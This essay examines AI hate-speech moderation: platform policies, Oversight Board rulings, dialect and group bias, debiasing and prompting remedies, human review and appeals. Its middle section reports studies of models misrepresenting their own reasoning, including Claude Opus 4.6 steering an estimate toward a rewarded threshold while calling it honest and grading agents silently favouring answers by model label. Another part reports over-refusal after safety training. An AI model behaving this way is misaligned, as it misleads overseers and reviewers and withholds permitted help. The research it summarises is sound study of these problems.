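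YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists immigration status alongside sex, religion and race, and doesn't give it a lower tier of protection. YouTube may make exceptions for material in the public interest, such as campaign speeches and parliamentary debates, but it warns that this "is not a pass to promote hate speech". An ordinary user's comment about immigrants in government wouldn't obviously qualify for an exception. Whether the comment breaks the rules at all depends on whether a moderator thinks it incites hatred.

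The introduction to Meta's policy still lists expressions of contempt or disgust as content Meta removes, but the detailed rules no longer give "I hate" or "I can't stand" as examples. A language model given the whole policy could reasonably classify "I really can't stand women like you" as either a violation or allowed. The policy also exempts some cursing at a gender during a romantic break-up, so Meta treats some hostile remarks about women or men as personal.

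### Disagreements over political speech

Free speech and civil rights groups disagree about whether this much room for political speech is justified. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, called Meta's looser rules promising and quoted the company's argument that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. GLAAD, which campaigns for LGBTQ people, responded to a later ruling on posts about trans people by saying that their humanity "is not a matter of 'public debate'". The digital rights group EFF welcomed the move towards freer expression but hoped Meta would apply it uniformly, not just to the most heated American political topics. It later said the changes to the hateful conduct policy were concerning.

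These positions conflict most directly when a post can be read as either a political argument or an attack on people. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on several such posts in April 2025 and was divided each time.

One was a German post that told people to stop coming to the country because it needed no more "gang rape specialists", and blamed the Green Party's immigration policy. The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) explains that Meta bans such accusations only if they concern more than half of a group. If it is unclear how many people a post refers to, Meta's moderators leave it up, as they did here. Most of the board thought the post clearly generalised about immigrants and should come down. A minority disagreed because the post didn't say that all or most immigrants were rapists, and because the link between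 migration and crime was a legitimate election topic.

The majority wanted Meta to reverse its default, so that a user who meant only some immigrants would have to write "some". The minority objected that this would burden people with having to explain themselves. Changing the default, like moving a classifier's threshold, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), by contrast, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a video of a woman confronting a trans woman in a university bathroom. The caption calls the trans woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why "this" is tolerated. Meta argued that the caption might object to the bathroom policy rather than to the trans woman herself, and that removing ambiguous attacks would stop people from discussing ideas. The majority found no direct attack, even under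 the rules in force before January 2025. A minority thought the post clearly called for excluding trans women and broke those earlier rules, but the whole board agreed that it complied with the new ones.

Meta would have allowed the video post even if it had contained a clear call for exclusion. Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) explains that the company considered the post newsworthy because there was considerable political debate about trans people's access to bathrooms. A language model therefore can't always tell from a post's text alone whether it breaks Meta's rules. It would also need to know what people are debating and whether Meta considers the post newsworthy.

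The board members also disagreed about how likely harm must be before a platform removes political speech. Those who would have left the German post up wanted evidence that it would incite likely and imminent violence or discrimination. The majority thought Meta could also consider the combined effect of many such posts. This disagreement affects how researchers should label test data, since a labeler who requires imminent harm will call far fewer political statements hateful than one who considers their combined effect.

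Human moderators also miss attacks that a post doesn't spell out. In the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022), about 40 moderators had approved a post that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats. The board inferred that they were looking only for explicit comparisons. A model that excuses veiled hate as discussion may also be applying a rule too literally.

### Testing for a consistent exemption

A moderator can detect an unfair excuse by changing the group name in a sentence, without settling where opinion ends and hate begins. Suppose a site gives women and trans people the same protection, and a moderator tests a model with "I have so much disdain for these women" and "I have so much disdain for these trans people". If the model flags both, it applies a strict rule to both groups. If it passes both as opinion, it applies a consistent exemption, and the moderator can check whether the site's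 rules allow one. If it passes only the sentence about women, at least one verdict is wrong, unless the difference in wording changes the meaning.

The test doesn't show which verdict is wrong. By HateCheck's labels, the error is passing the sentence about women. On a platform that permits expressions of disdain, the error would be flagging the sentence about trans people. Hy4's gap could then mean that it over-moderates statements about the other groups rather than under-moderating statements about women.

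A model can be wrong to excuse hateful statements even when it treats every group the same. If it passed every hateful statement as opinion, its excess error would be zero for all seven groups. A site therefore also needs to measure the ordinary false negative rate against its own rules.

Different verdicts can be correct when a site's rules protect groups differently. A model that enforces Meta's policy could correctly allow the statement about immigrants in government and flag the same statement about Muslims, because Meta bans calls for political exclusion based on religion but not immigration status. YouTube protects both groups, so the two statements should get the same verdict there unless their context differs. Wang and Song's main prompt gave Hy4 no policy that treated immigrants differently. Women are a clearer case, because HateCheck's definition, Meta and YouTube all protect both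 sex and gender identity. Adding HateCheck's definition to the prompt didn't close the gap for women.

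## Whether a model's stated reason explains its verdict

Suppose a model allows the post "In my opinion, people of that religion can't be trusted", and its stated reason is that the post is only an opinion. That reason could be the cause of the verdict, a justification generated to fit the verdict, or a rule presented as the basis for the verdict, such as "opinions are allowed". Testing the model on slightly changed versions of the post can help distinguish these possibilities.

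| What the reason might be | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | Delete "In my opinion" | The model now flags the post |
| A later justification | Delete "In my opinion" | The model still passes the post but gives a new reason |
| A rule it applies | Name another group with the same protection | The model passes that post too, for the same reason |

A language model writes one word at a time, so a reason that comes after the verdict can't have caused it. Reasoning that comes first could have, but the model might have given the same answer without it. To find out, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in such tests on Claude models, the reasoning's influence on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

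### Reasons that leave out what moved the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues first clearly demonstrated that a model's stated reason can leave out what influenced its answer, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Turpin's team also used questions about social stereotypes. The models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the stereotyped trait, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026).

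In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 justified one choice by the younger woman's problem-solving skills and another by the older woman's experience, but none of its explanations mentioned gender.

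Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a score. They measure how much the answers shift when they change each fact in the question, and how often the explanations mention that fact. The score is the correlation between the two. In an invented moderation example, changing a swear word shifts a model's verdicts by 0.6, changing a group name shifts them by 0.3, and changing a hostile claim shifts them by 0.05. The model's explanations mention the swear word 5% of the time, the group name 20% and the hostile claim 90%. The correlation is about −0.92 because the explanations most often mention the hostile claim, which affects the verdicts least.

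A factor missing from a model's explanation can also change how the model describes the facts it includes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had Claude Sonnet 4 judge pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, its stated reason for rejecting one application was the applicant's debts, and its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed the same debts. A single pair could be chance, but across 2,500 applications the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, only 12.4% of the model's responses gave religion as a reason.

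### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, do better on such tests, though unevenly. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) measured how often models that had followed a cue described its influence. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. A later 2025 study by Chen and others, which Young summarises, used different cues and found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

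Young repeated that test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, and the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress what they know, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a moderation reviewer who sees only a short rationale gets the less informative text.

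These rates also depend on what researchers count as a mention. Young reports that three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) quotes a model comparing two posts that contained the same racial slur. The model alluded to the connotations of the names, but the study didn't count that as mentioning race or gender.

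Asking a model what influenced its answer isn't a reliable way to find out. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave eleven models questions containing hints at wrong answers. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, but this includes trials where they ignored the hint and had no influence to report. When Mehta told them to look for hints, they always mentioned the hint if there was one, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of the questions that had none. The 68.2% may be too high, because a program searched the responses for words such as "hint" and could have counted "I see no hints" as a report.

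In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models often ignore planted hints. They therefore tested influences that models do respond to. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and said that an estimate below 40 million would send money to a good cause. The model started at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly writing that this was its honest estimate. A Qwen model wrote openly that it should aim for the number that helped the good cause.

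Another of their tests is closer to moderation because the models judged text. Coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI graded answers that one model had written but that were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled with the names of more capable models, and mostly gave no sign of having used the names. These experiments make it plausible that a group name or a dialect could influence a hate speech verdict in the same hidden way, but none of them measured this.

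### Whether models stand by their reasons

*Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (Mothilal, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are consistent with the reasons they give for their toxicity verdicts. This test doesn't require knowing what caused the verdicts. The study used three Llama models and Ministral-8B, with 1,024 texts from each of five collections, including HateXplain, ToxiGen and Civil Comments.

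Each model first said whether a text was toxic and listed reasons that had to be "jointly sufficient". In new conversations, the researchers showed it the text with some or all of those reasons and asked whether any more were needed. They expected three things of a consistent model:

- It adds nothing to its full list, either from the text or from outside knowledge.
- It accepts any one of its reasons as enough to call a text toxic, since a single threat makes a text toxic.
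- It asks for more if one reason is missing from its case that a text is harmless, since a harmless text must contain no threat, no slur and no other violation.

The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine the model's answer with the probabilities it gave to its own words. For example, the score for whether a single reason is enough is

RS = w × C × (1 − I)

Here w is 1 if the model accepts the reason as enough, 0.5 if it is doubtful and 0.1 if it rejects the reason. C is the model's confidence in that answer, and I measures how confident it is in any extra reasons and how new they are. In an invented example, a model accepts a reason with a confidence of 0.8 but adds others that give an I of 0.4, so it scores 1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48. If it had rejected the reason with the same C and I, it would have scored 0.048.

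The table gives the average over the five collections.

| What the score measures | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, relevant reasons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Varied reasons | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Extra reasons from the text (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Extra reasons from outside (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
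| One reason is enough for "toxic" | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Every reason is needed for "not toxic" | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Llama 70B gave the best reasons and accepted its full list of reasons at least about 90% of the time. Its scores for extra reasons look poor only because they cover the few cases in which it added any. Llama 8B accepted its full list for roughly half the texts, yet added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral accepted its list only three times in the study.

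When the researchers asked whether a single reason was enough, 60% to 75% of Llama 3B's answers and 51% to 61% of Ministral's had nothing to do with the question. Llama 8B refused to judge about 3% of the texts. In one refusal, it said it couldn't generate toxic text, although the prompt hadn't asked for any.

The low scores for single reasons are harder to interpret. The first prompt asked for reasons that were sufficient together, so a model that later calls one of them insufficient isn't necessarily contradicting itself. Llama 70B accepted its full lists but usually rejected single reasons, which fits that instruction. Mothilal and colleagues note that Ministral nearly always asked for more reasons, whatever the verdict. Its score of 0.30 in the last row is therefore not a sign of good reasoning.

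### Toxicity verdicts under argument

The models in that study were small or fairly old. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its toxicity test used 100 borderline texts from ToxiGen for each answer format. Language models wrote an argument for each verdict on each text, so the judges could see a case for either side. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts changed.

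| Test | "Toxic" or "benign" | Scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same question repeated | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Arguments for both sides, order reversed | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Argument against the model's verdict | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Extended debate with another model | 68.6% | 62.4% |

The order of the two arguments made little difference. Presenting only an argument for the opposite side changed about one verdict in seven, although the text stayed the same. The debate figures count a text if any of three opposing models changed the verdict, so a single opponent would have changed fewer. Models also differed widely in how often they kept their verdicts. Averaged over all the kinds of pressure in the study, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 92% of its "toxic" or "benign" verdicts and the ordinary Grok-4.1 kept 57%.

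When there were two possible answers, about half of the changes were towards "toxic", so pressure could produce both wrongful flags and missed hate. On the five-point scale, roughly 70% of changes were towards "benign".

Across the study's five labelled data sets, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were away from the correct label, as were 70% of the changes in debates. The paper attributes this to models giving in to pressure. But a model that judges 60% of borderline texts correctly would also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction if it changed verdicts at random. The scripted-pressure figures therefore show that the arguments rarely helped, not that they were especially misleading.

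The debate results matter mainly for appeals, because most moderation systems give one verdict and never receive a reply. The results also matter for written reasons in general, because if models can argue for either verdict, a persuasive reason is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

### What the excuse of opinion reveals

A model's stated reason can show that it applies a rule inconsistently, even if the reason had no effect on the verdict. Some models in the previous section excused a sentence as "personal dislike" when it was about women but not when it was about trans people, so they were probably not applying their stated rule evenly.

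Sometimes a reader can tell from a single stated reason that something is wrong, without knowing whether that reason influenced the model's verdict. Ministral judged the sentence "the notion that science is a male endeavor is scientifically sound" to be harmless, calling it a "Scientific Discussion" that made no generalisations based on gender, and later "a historical perspective". The sentence does generalise about gender, and it contains no history.

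A citation to a site's policy is harder to assess. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their labels. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen 3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of "rude" and Qwen tended to cite the exceptions. Each model may have based its label on the rule it cited, or chosen the rule to fit the label. Between 95% and 96% of a model's labels stayed the same when the amount of policy text in the prompt changed, so most verdicts probably didn't depend on the detailed rules.

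Changing the policy is a stronger test. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses one policy that allows slurs unless they dehumanise people and another that bans all slurs. A post with a slur but no dehumanising content should stay up under the first policy and come down under the second. A model that removes the post under both policies isn't following the first, even if it cites that policy.

### The reviewer who reads the reason first

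A reviewer who reads the model's reason before deciding may look only for what that reason mentions. If a model flags a friendly post in African American English because of its dialect but gives "hostile tone" as the reason, the reviewer may look for hostility. To find the true cause, someone would have to compare the verdict with one on the same message in Standard American English, but a reviewer normally sees only one version.

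In *Explain the Flag* (2026), language models tended to add extra details, some of them irrelevant, to justify wrong verdicts. Annotators rated the explanations that models wrote for hate speech flags, and noted that some exaggerated how toxic a text was. English and French explanations still scored around 4 out of 5 or higher. A hurried reviewer could mistake the extra detail for stronger evidence, but the study rated only the quality of the explanations, not whether reading them changed anyone's decision.

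The reviewer can still check whether the reason describes the post accurately and whether the site has the rule the reason cites. A reason can pass both checks but omit what caused the verdict. For example, "This insults a person" may be true of a post that the model would have allowed if the post had named a different group.

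## What reduces the errors

A site whose moderation system makes too many errors can retrain it, reword its prompt, show it more of the conversation or leave more decisions to people. Several tests of these remedies counted only one kind of error. That can make a remedy look better than it is, because any system that flags less of everything will make fewer wrongful flags.

### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

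The earliest remedies targeted classifiers that had learned from biased labels to treat African American English (AAE) as a sign of offence. In 2020, Xia and colleagues left the labels uncorrected and tried to keep a classifier from using dialect. In their system, an encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier used those numbers to predict whether the tweet was toxic, and an adversary used them to predict whether it was in AAE.

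The encoder and classifier first trained without the adversary, so the numbers contained anything that helped to predict toxicity, including dialect. Two steps then alternated. In one, the adversary learned to recognise AAE from the numbers. In the other, the encoder and classifier learned to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the training tweets:

α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5)

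Here H(x) is the encoder's output for tweet x, C is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the tweet is toxic, y is the human label, and D is the adversary's estimate of the probability that the tweet is in AAE. L is a penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from its target. The first term trains the model to detect toxicity. The second is smallest when the adversary's estimate is 0.5, which means it cannot distinguish AAE tweets from others. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, so the second term had 19 times the weight of the first.

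In an invented example, the classifier gives a toxic AAE tweet a 0.9 probability of being toxic, and the adversary gives it a 0.9 probability of being AAE. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the two terms are 0.11 and 1.20 before weighting, and the weighted total is 1.15. If the encoder hides the dialect, the adversary's estimate drops to 0.5 and the classifier's to 0.8, which lowers the total to 0.67. Training favours the second outcome, although the classifier now assigns a lower probability to the correct label.

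The table shows how often the classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets as offensive or abusive. Blodgett's tweets have no toxicity labels, so the researchers assumed that all 20,000 in their sample were harmless.

| Training data | AAE tweets tested | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta set | Founta set | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta set | Blodgett's tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
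| Davidson set | Davidson set | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson set | Blodgett's tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped a little on the Founta set and failed on the Davidson set. Overall accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each. Xia and colleagues blame the failure on the test data, which had only 49 harmless AAE tweets. That could explain the third row, where the rise is about two tweets, but not the fourth, which is based on 20,000 tweets. A more likely cause is that annotators had marked nearly all the AAE tweets in the Davidson set as toxic, which left the classifier with very few examples of harmless AAE.

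The paper gives no false positive rate for non-AAE tweets and no miss rate for AAE tweets. The improvement on the Founta set could therefore come from flagging fewer tweets in every dialect, and it's unclear whether the gap between dialects narrowed. Training for longer removed more information about dialect, but after six to eight passes through the data the classifier also became much worse at detecting toxicity.

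### Correcting the labels

A year later, Zhou and colleagues tested two other kinds of automated debiasing on the Founta set, using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The first kind trains the classifier together with a crude model that sees only the suspected cue, such as the number of swear words in a tweet. Since the crude model already predicts whatever the cue can predict, training pushes the main classifier to learn more from the rest of the text. The researchers then discard the crude model. The second kind keeps only a third of the training tweets, for example those that are hardest for a model to learn, because a simple cue is more likely to reveal the label of an easy tweet.

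When the crude model was given swear words, slurs and group names, the classifier flagged 45% of harmless tweets with swear words, down from 65%. But its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on all tweets with swear words also fell, from 0.97 to 0.90. Since the classifier wrongly flagged fewer of these tweets, its F1 could fall only if it missed more toxic ones.

Zhou and colleagues then tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in the English more typical of white users. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier labeled the rewrite harmless, the researchers changed the tweet's label to "non-toxic". This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

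The table compares these methods. The third and fourth columns come from a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race. These tweets have no toxicity labels.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | All tweets by African American users flagged | All tweets by white users flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.923 |
| With a crude dialect model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 0.923 |
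| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 0.926 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 0.916 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased labels. The results support this only weakly. Training on the hardest third of the tweets came within about a percentage point of relabelling on harmless AAE tweets. Relabelling also reduced the ratio between the two groups of users from 1.74 to 1.53, but training on a random third, which does nothing to remove bias, reduced it to 1.60.

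The test probably undervalues relabelling, because its labels come from the same annotators as the training labels. A model that correctly passes a harmless AAE tweet gets a worse score if those annotators called the tweet toxic. But GPT-3's rewrites changed more than dialect. One replaced the n-word ending in "-a" with "guy", and a classifier could pass such a rewrite because the word was gone. Zhou and colleagues warn against using this method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators.

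These experiments date from when operators trained their own classifiers. An operator who rents a commercial language model usually can't retrain it this way, but one who runs an open-weight model can alter its internal activity instead. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers located the layers most responsible for the preference for Standard American English and shifted those layers' activity in the direction associated with AAE. This technique, activation steering, needs no training. It improved the match between the dialect of a text and that of the model's continuation about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included prompting and fine-tuning. The researchers did not test whether steering stops a model from calling harmless AAE posts offensive.

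### Definitions in the prompt

Changing the prompt is much cheaper than retraining, and the simplest change is to tell the model what to look for. Kumar and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 comments, half of them toxic. With Jigsaw's definition of toxicity in the prompt, the model caught 84% of the toxic comments, but its precision of 0.69 implies it wrongly flagged about 38% of the acceptable ones. Without the definition, it caught only about 13% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 2% of the acceptable ones.

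Removing the definition hurt detection more than raising the threshold did. In the larger test on 10,000 comments, GPT-3.5 with the definition caught 34% of the toxic comments at the strictest cut-off, with a precision of 0.88. Without the definition, it caught far fewer at a similar precision. The two samples differ, but the gap is large.

Once GPT-3.5 had the basic rules, adding more had little effect. Kumar and colleagues added Reddit's site-wide etiquette to the rules of three communities. In the film community, recall rose from 68% to 72% and precision fell from 95% to 92%. In the science community, precision rose from 87% to 95%, but recall stayed at 11%. Asking the model to think step by step made no consistent difference. Detailed enforcement rules had a much larger effect on the newer models in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky study, so the GPT-3.5 result may not hold for current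 systems.

A definition can also name the groups it protects. Wang and Song tested whether this helps when a model misses more hate against some groups than others. They added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex and gender identity, to the prompt and reran the identical sentences about seven groups. The table shows a group's excess misses, in percentage points, for the two models with the largest gaps.

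| Model and group | Without definition | With definition | Plausible range of the change (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4, women | 8.3 | 6.7 | −3.7 to +0.5 |
| DeepSeek, women | 4.4 | 2.6 | −4.1 to +0.5 |
| Hy4, immigrants | 2.9 | 6.7 | +1.8 to +6.1 |

The definition may have helped women somewhat. Wang and Song say that it left the gap intact, but the ranges are consistent with both no change and a reduction of about four points, which would close nearly half of Hy4's gap and most of DeepSeek's. The experiment does show that naming a group isn't enough to close the gap. DeepSeek still didn't flag the threat to murder "that woman", now on the grounds that the speaker "does not target her for being a member of a protected group". It flagged the same threat against all six other groups.

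The definition clearly made Hy4 worse at catching hate against immigrants. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, explaining that the definition didn't list immigrants. Hy4's reading is defensible, but HateCheck labels those sentences hateful, so its definition doesn't quite match its own labels. A site that protects immigrants, as YouTube does, could lose some of that protection by copying this definition into its prompt.

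### Definitions and reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang tried using definitions to help systems recognize reclaimed slurs, which most of the eight systems they tested had failed to distinguish from derogatory ones. They added a sentence to the hate speech policy for Google's guard model ShieldGemma, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain they report.

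This gain doesn't mean that ShieldGemma learned to recognise reclaimed slurs, because its average probability of a violation fell for both reclaimed posts (by 0.13) and derogatory ones (by 0.06). With the threshold still at 0.5, more posts of both kinds could pass. Chance and Chang conclude that the system became no better at telling the two apart. That may be slightly too harsh, since the scores for reclaimed posts fell about twice as far, but the paper doesn't report an AUC, which would show whether the system improved.

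A fairly high F1 is also easy to get here, because about 59% of the posts were reclaimed. A program that labeled every post reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma scored below that even after its improvement.

Chance and Chang added full definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" to the prompts for models that could answer in words. The definitions improved F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but reduced it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama, whose changed verdicts were wrong more often than right. All the models also began to repeat the definitions in their rationales. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the new prompt, became the most characteristic word in their explanations of why the n-word was *derogatory*. A reviewer might conclude from such a rationale that the model had applied the definition, when it had mainly adopted its vocabulary.

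Chance and Chang did not try definitions on Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, which they class as impossible to steer with a prompt. Sites that use guard models with a fixed policy have to either switch to another system or wait for the developer to correct such errors.

Explaining quotation to GPT-4 worked much better. As described earlier, it sharply cut wrongful flags on counter-speech with almost no loss of recall. The likely reason is that the text usually shows quotation but often doesn't show the speaker's identity, and a definition can't supply facts that are missing from the post.

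### Showing the model the conversation

Some of the information a model lacks is in the comment that a post replies to. In an invented example, "Shut up, you liar!" looks like an insult until the model is given the comment it answers, "I just won the lottery!" Context can also reveal hate in a post that would be harmless in most conversations, such as "So should the rest of them" in reply to news that an immigrant family has been deported.

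Kumar and colleagues collected 8,859 errors that GPT-3.5 had made on live Reddit comments in late 2023. For the 4,131 errors on replies, they added the parent comment to the prompt and ran the model again. This corrected 40% of the wrongful flags, 6% of the misses and 35% of the errors overall. By those percentages, the parent comment fixed about 1,400 of roughly 3,500 wrongful flags and fewer than 40 of roughly 600 misses.

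The experiment probably overstates the benefit because it included only comments that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, so a new prompt could correct errors but couldn't introduce any. To learn whether context improves moderation overall, the researchers would also need to rerun the comments that GPT-3.5 had judged correctly and count how many verdicts became wrong.

Some of the corrections may not be improvements. Kumar and colleagues counted a flag as wrongful if Reddit's moderators had left the comment up. When two raters examined such flags in the world news community, they agreed with GPT-3.5 in 48% of cases, including one in which a user had sworn at another and called them an idiot. If a parent comment leads the model to pass an insult like that, the study counts the change as a success.

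This remedy only requires the site to retrieve the earlier comment and pay for a longer prompt. Most of the measured benefit is fewer wrongful flags, so a site that mainly worries about missed hate has less to gain.

### Weaker safety training

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* found that models with stronger safety training detected explicit and implied hate more accurately than "uncensored" models, which have little safety training. The former were right 69.0% of the time and the latter 64.1%. Some people suspect instead that safety training causes the bias, since a model trained to avoid offensive subjects might flag harmless text as offensive, and that an uncensored model might judge more objectively.

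The published version gives the safety-trained models a lead of about 5 points, down from almost 15 in the 2025 preprint, where they scored 78.7%. It warns that it compares models as people deploy them, and these may differ in more than their safety training. The result is still evidence against the claim that removing safety training makes a model a better judge of hate speech. But overall accuracy doesn't show whether the uncensored models flagged less harmless text and missed more hate, or did worse on both.

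There is better evidence that safety training causes unnecessary refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared aligned and unaligned models on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution. In English, Gemma-3-27B refused 15% of the prompts with alignment and 1% without it, and Qwen3-32B refused 11% and 2%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 7% and 8%, so alignment doesn't always have this effect. In Thai, alignment raised Gemma's refusal rate from 0% to 21%. These figures don't measure wrongful labels, though.

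In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, uncensored models also changed their verdicts more than ordinary models did when the prompt told them to take on a political persona. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports that personas can affect ordinary models too. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B became more sensitive to hate against the left when given a left-wing persona, and to hate against the right when given a right-wing one. A site that asks a model to judge posts from one community's point of view could therefore make it more lenient towards attacks on other groups.

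### Annotators who know the community

Much of the bias against AAE came from labels, so better annotators are an obvious remedy. Zhou and colleagues want AAE speakers to label AAE posts, and Chance and Chang want the affected communities to help write the moderation policy.

The closest evidence to a measured effect comes from a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive. The experiment did not vary who the annotators were. It also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so how much hate such a classifier would miss is unknown.

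Community members also disagree with one another. In Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs, the annotators all came from affected communities but agreed only slightly more than they would have at random. A majority vote among such annotators can hide disagreement about what the rule should be. Recruiting them is also slow and expensive, and the work exposes them to abuse aimed at their own group. A site might gain more by asking them to write the rule for a few difficult kinds of post than by having them label thousands of examples.

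### Sending difficult posts to people

Human reviewers can look at a profile, a conversation or recent news before they decide. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the first of eight recommendations from the digital rights group EFF is that automated systems should help human moderators rather than replace them. Software can flag and rank posts, and people can interpret the context and handle sensitive cases.

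A site with more flagged posts than its reviewers can read could send them the ones on which the model is least confident. Wang and Song tested this approach on HateCheck by asking models to state their confidence. The AUC, here the probability that a correct verdict has a higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.93 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek, which is high enough to be useful. For MiniMax it was only 0.78, and 84% of its errors had a stated confidence of at least 0.9. A site that sent reviewers only the verdicts below 0.9 would leave those errors uncorrected.

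Confidence doesn't help with unequal treatment in any of these models. Their confidence in their errors was about the same across groups, so if it were used to choose cases for review, reviewers would not see a larger share of the missed hate against women than of other misses.

Chance and Chang propose sending human reviewers the posts whose meaning depends on who is speaking. This does not rely on the model's confidence, but it helps only if the reviewers can see more than the text of the post.

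Reviewing a model's flags can take a lot of work. On live Reddit comments, Kumar and colleagues found that moderators removed about 2% on average, and that GPT-3.5 caught 29% of those with a precision of 6.2%. At these rates, reviewers would read about 935 flagged comments out of every 10,000 posted to find 58 that moderators would have removed. The true share of correct flags may be much higher, because moderators overlook things. In an earlier study that Kumar and colleagues cite, a different system flagged comments that Reddit moderators had left up, and the moderators said they would have removed 95% of them.

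In an earlier post in the same series, EFF acknowledges that human review also exposes moderators to horrific material, often for little pay and with devastating effects on their mental health, and that automation can spare them some of it. Companies have financial reasons to automate too. According to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), Meta reportedly plans to send more of its requests for human review to language models by the end of the year. If so, when one model flags a post, the review may come from another model rather than a person.

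### Appeals

An appeal lets a user add context that the first decision lacked, such as "I'm gay, and this was a joke between friends." York and McSherry recommend letting users add such context and having human moderators decide appeals promptly. They also want companies to disclose when they use automation and to audit it regularly for bias.

European law requires less than that. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to have a complaint system, and its preamble says such systems must be "subject to human review where automated means are used". Verfassungsblog (2024), a site on constitutional law, argues that this wording applies to the system as a whole and not necessarily to each complaint. A platform might then comply by having staff supervise software that decides most appeals.

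The share of appealed removals that a platform reverses would be a useful measure, but York and McSherry don't give one. According to a leaked Meta document they cite, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. That figure isn't a reversal rate and doesn't concern hate speech. A reversal rate could also overstate how often removals are wrong, because people who appeal are probably more likely than others to have a good case.

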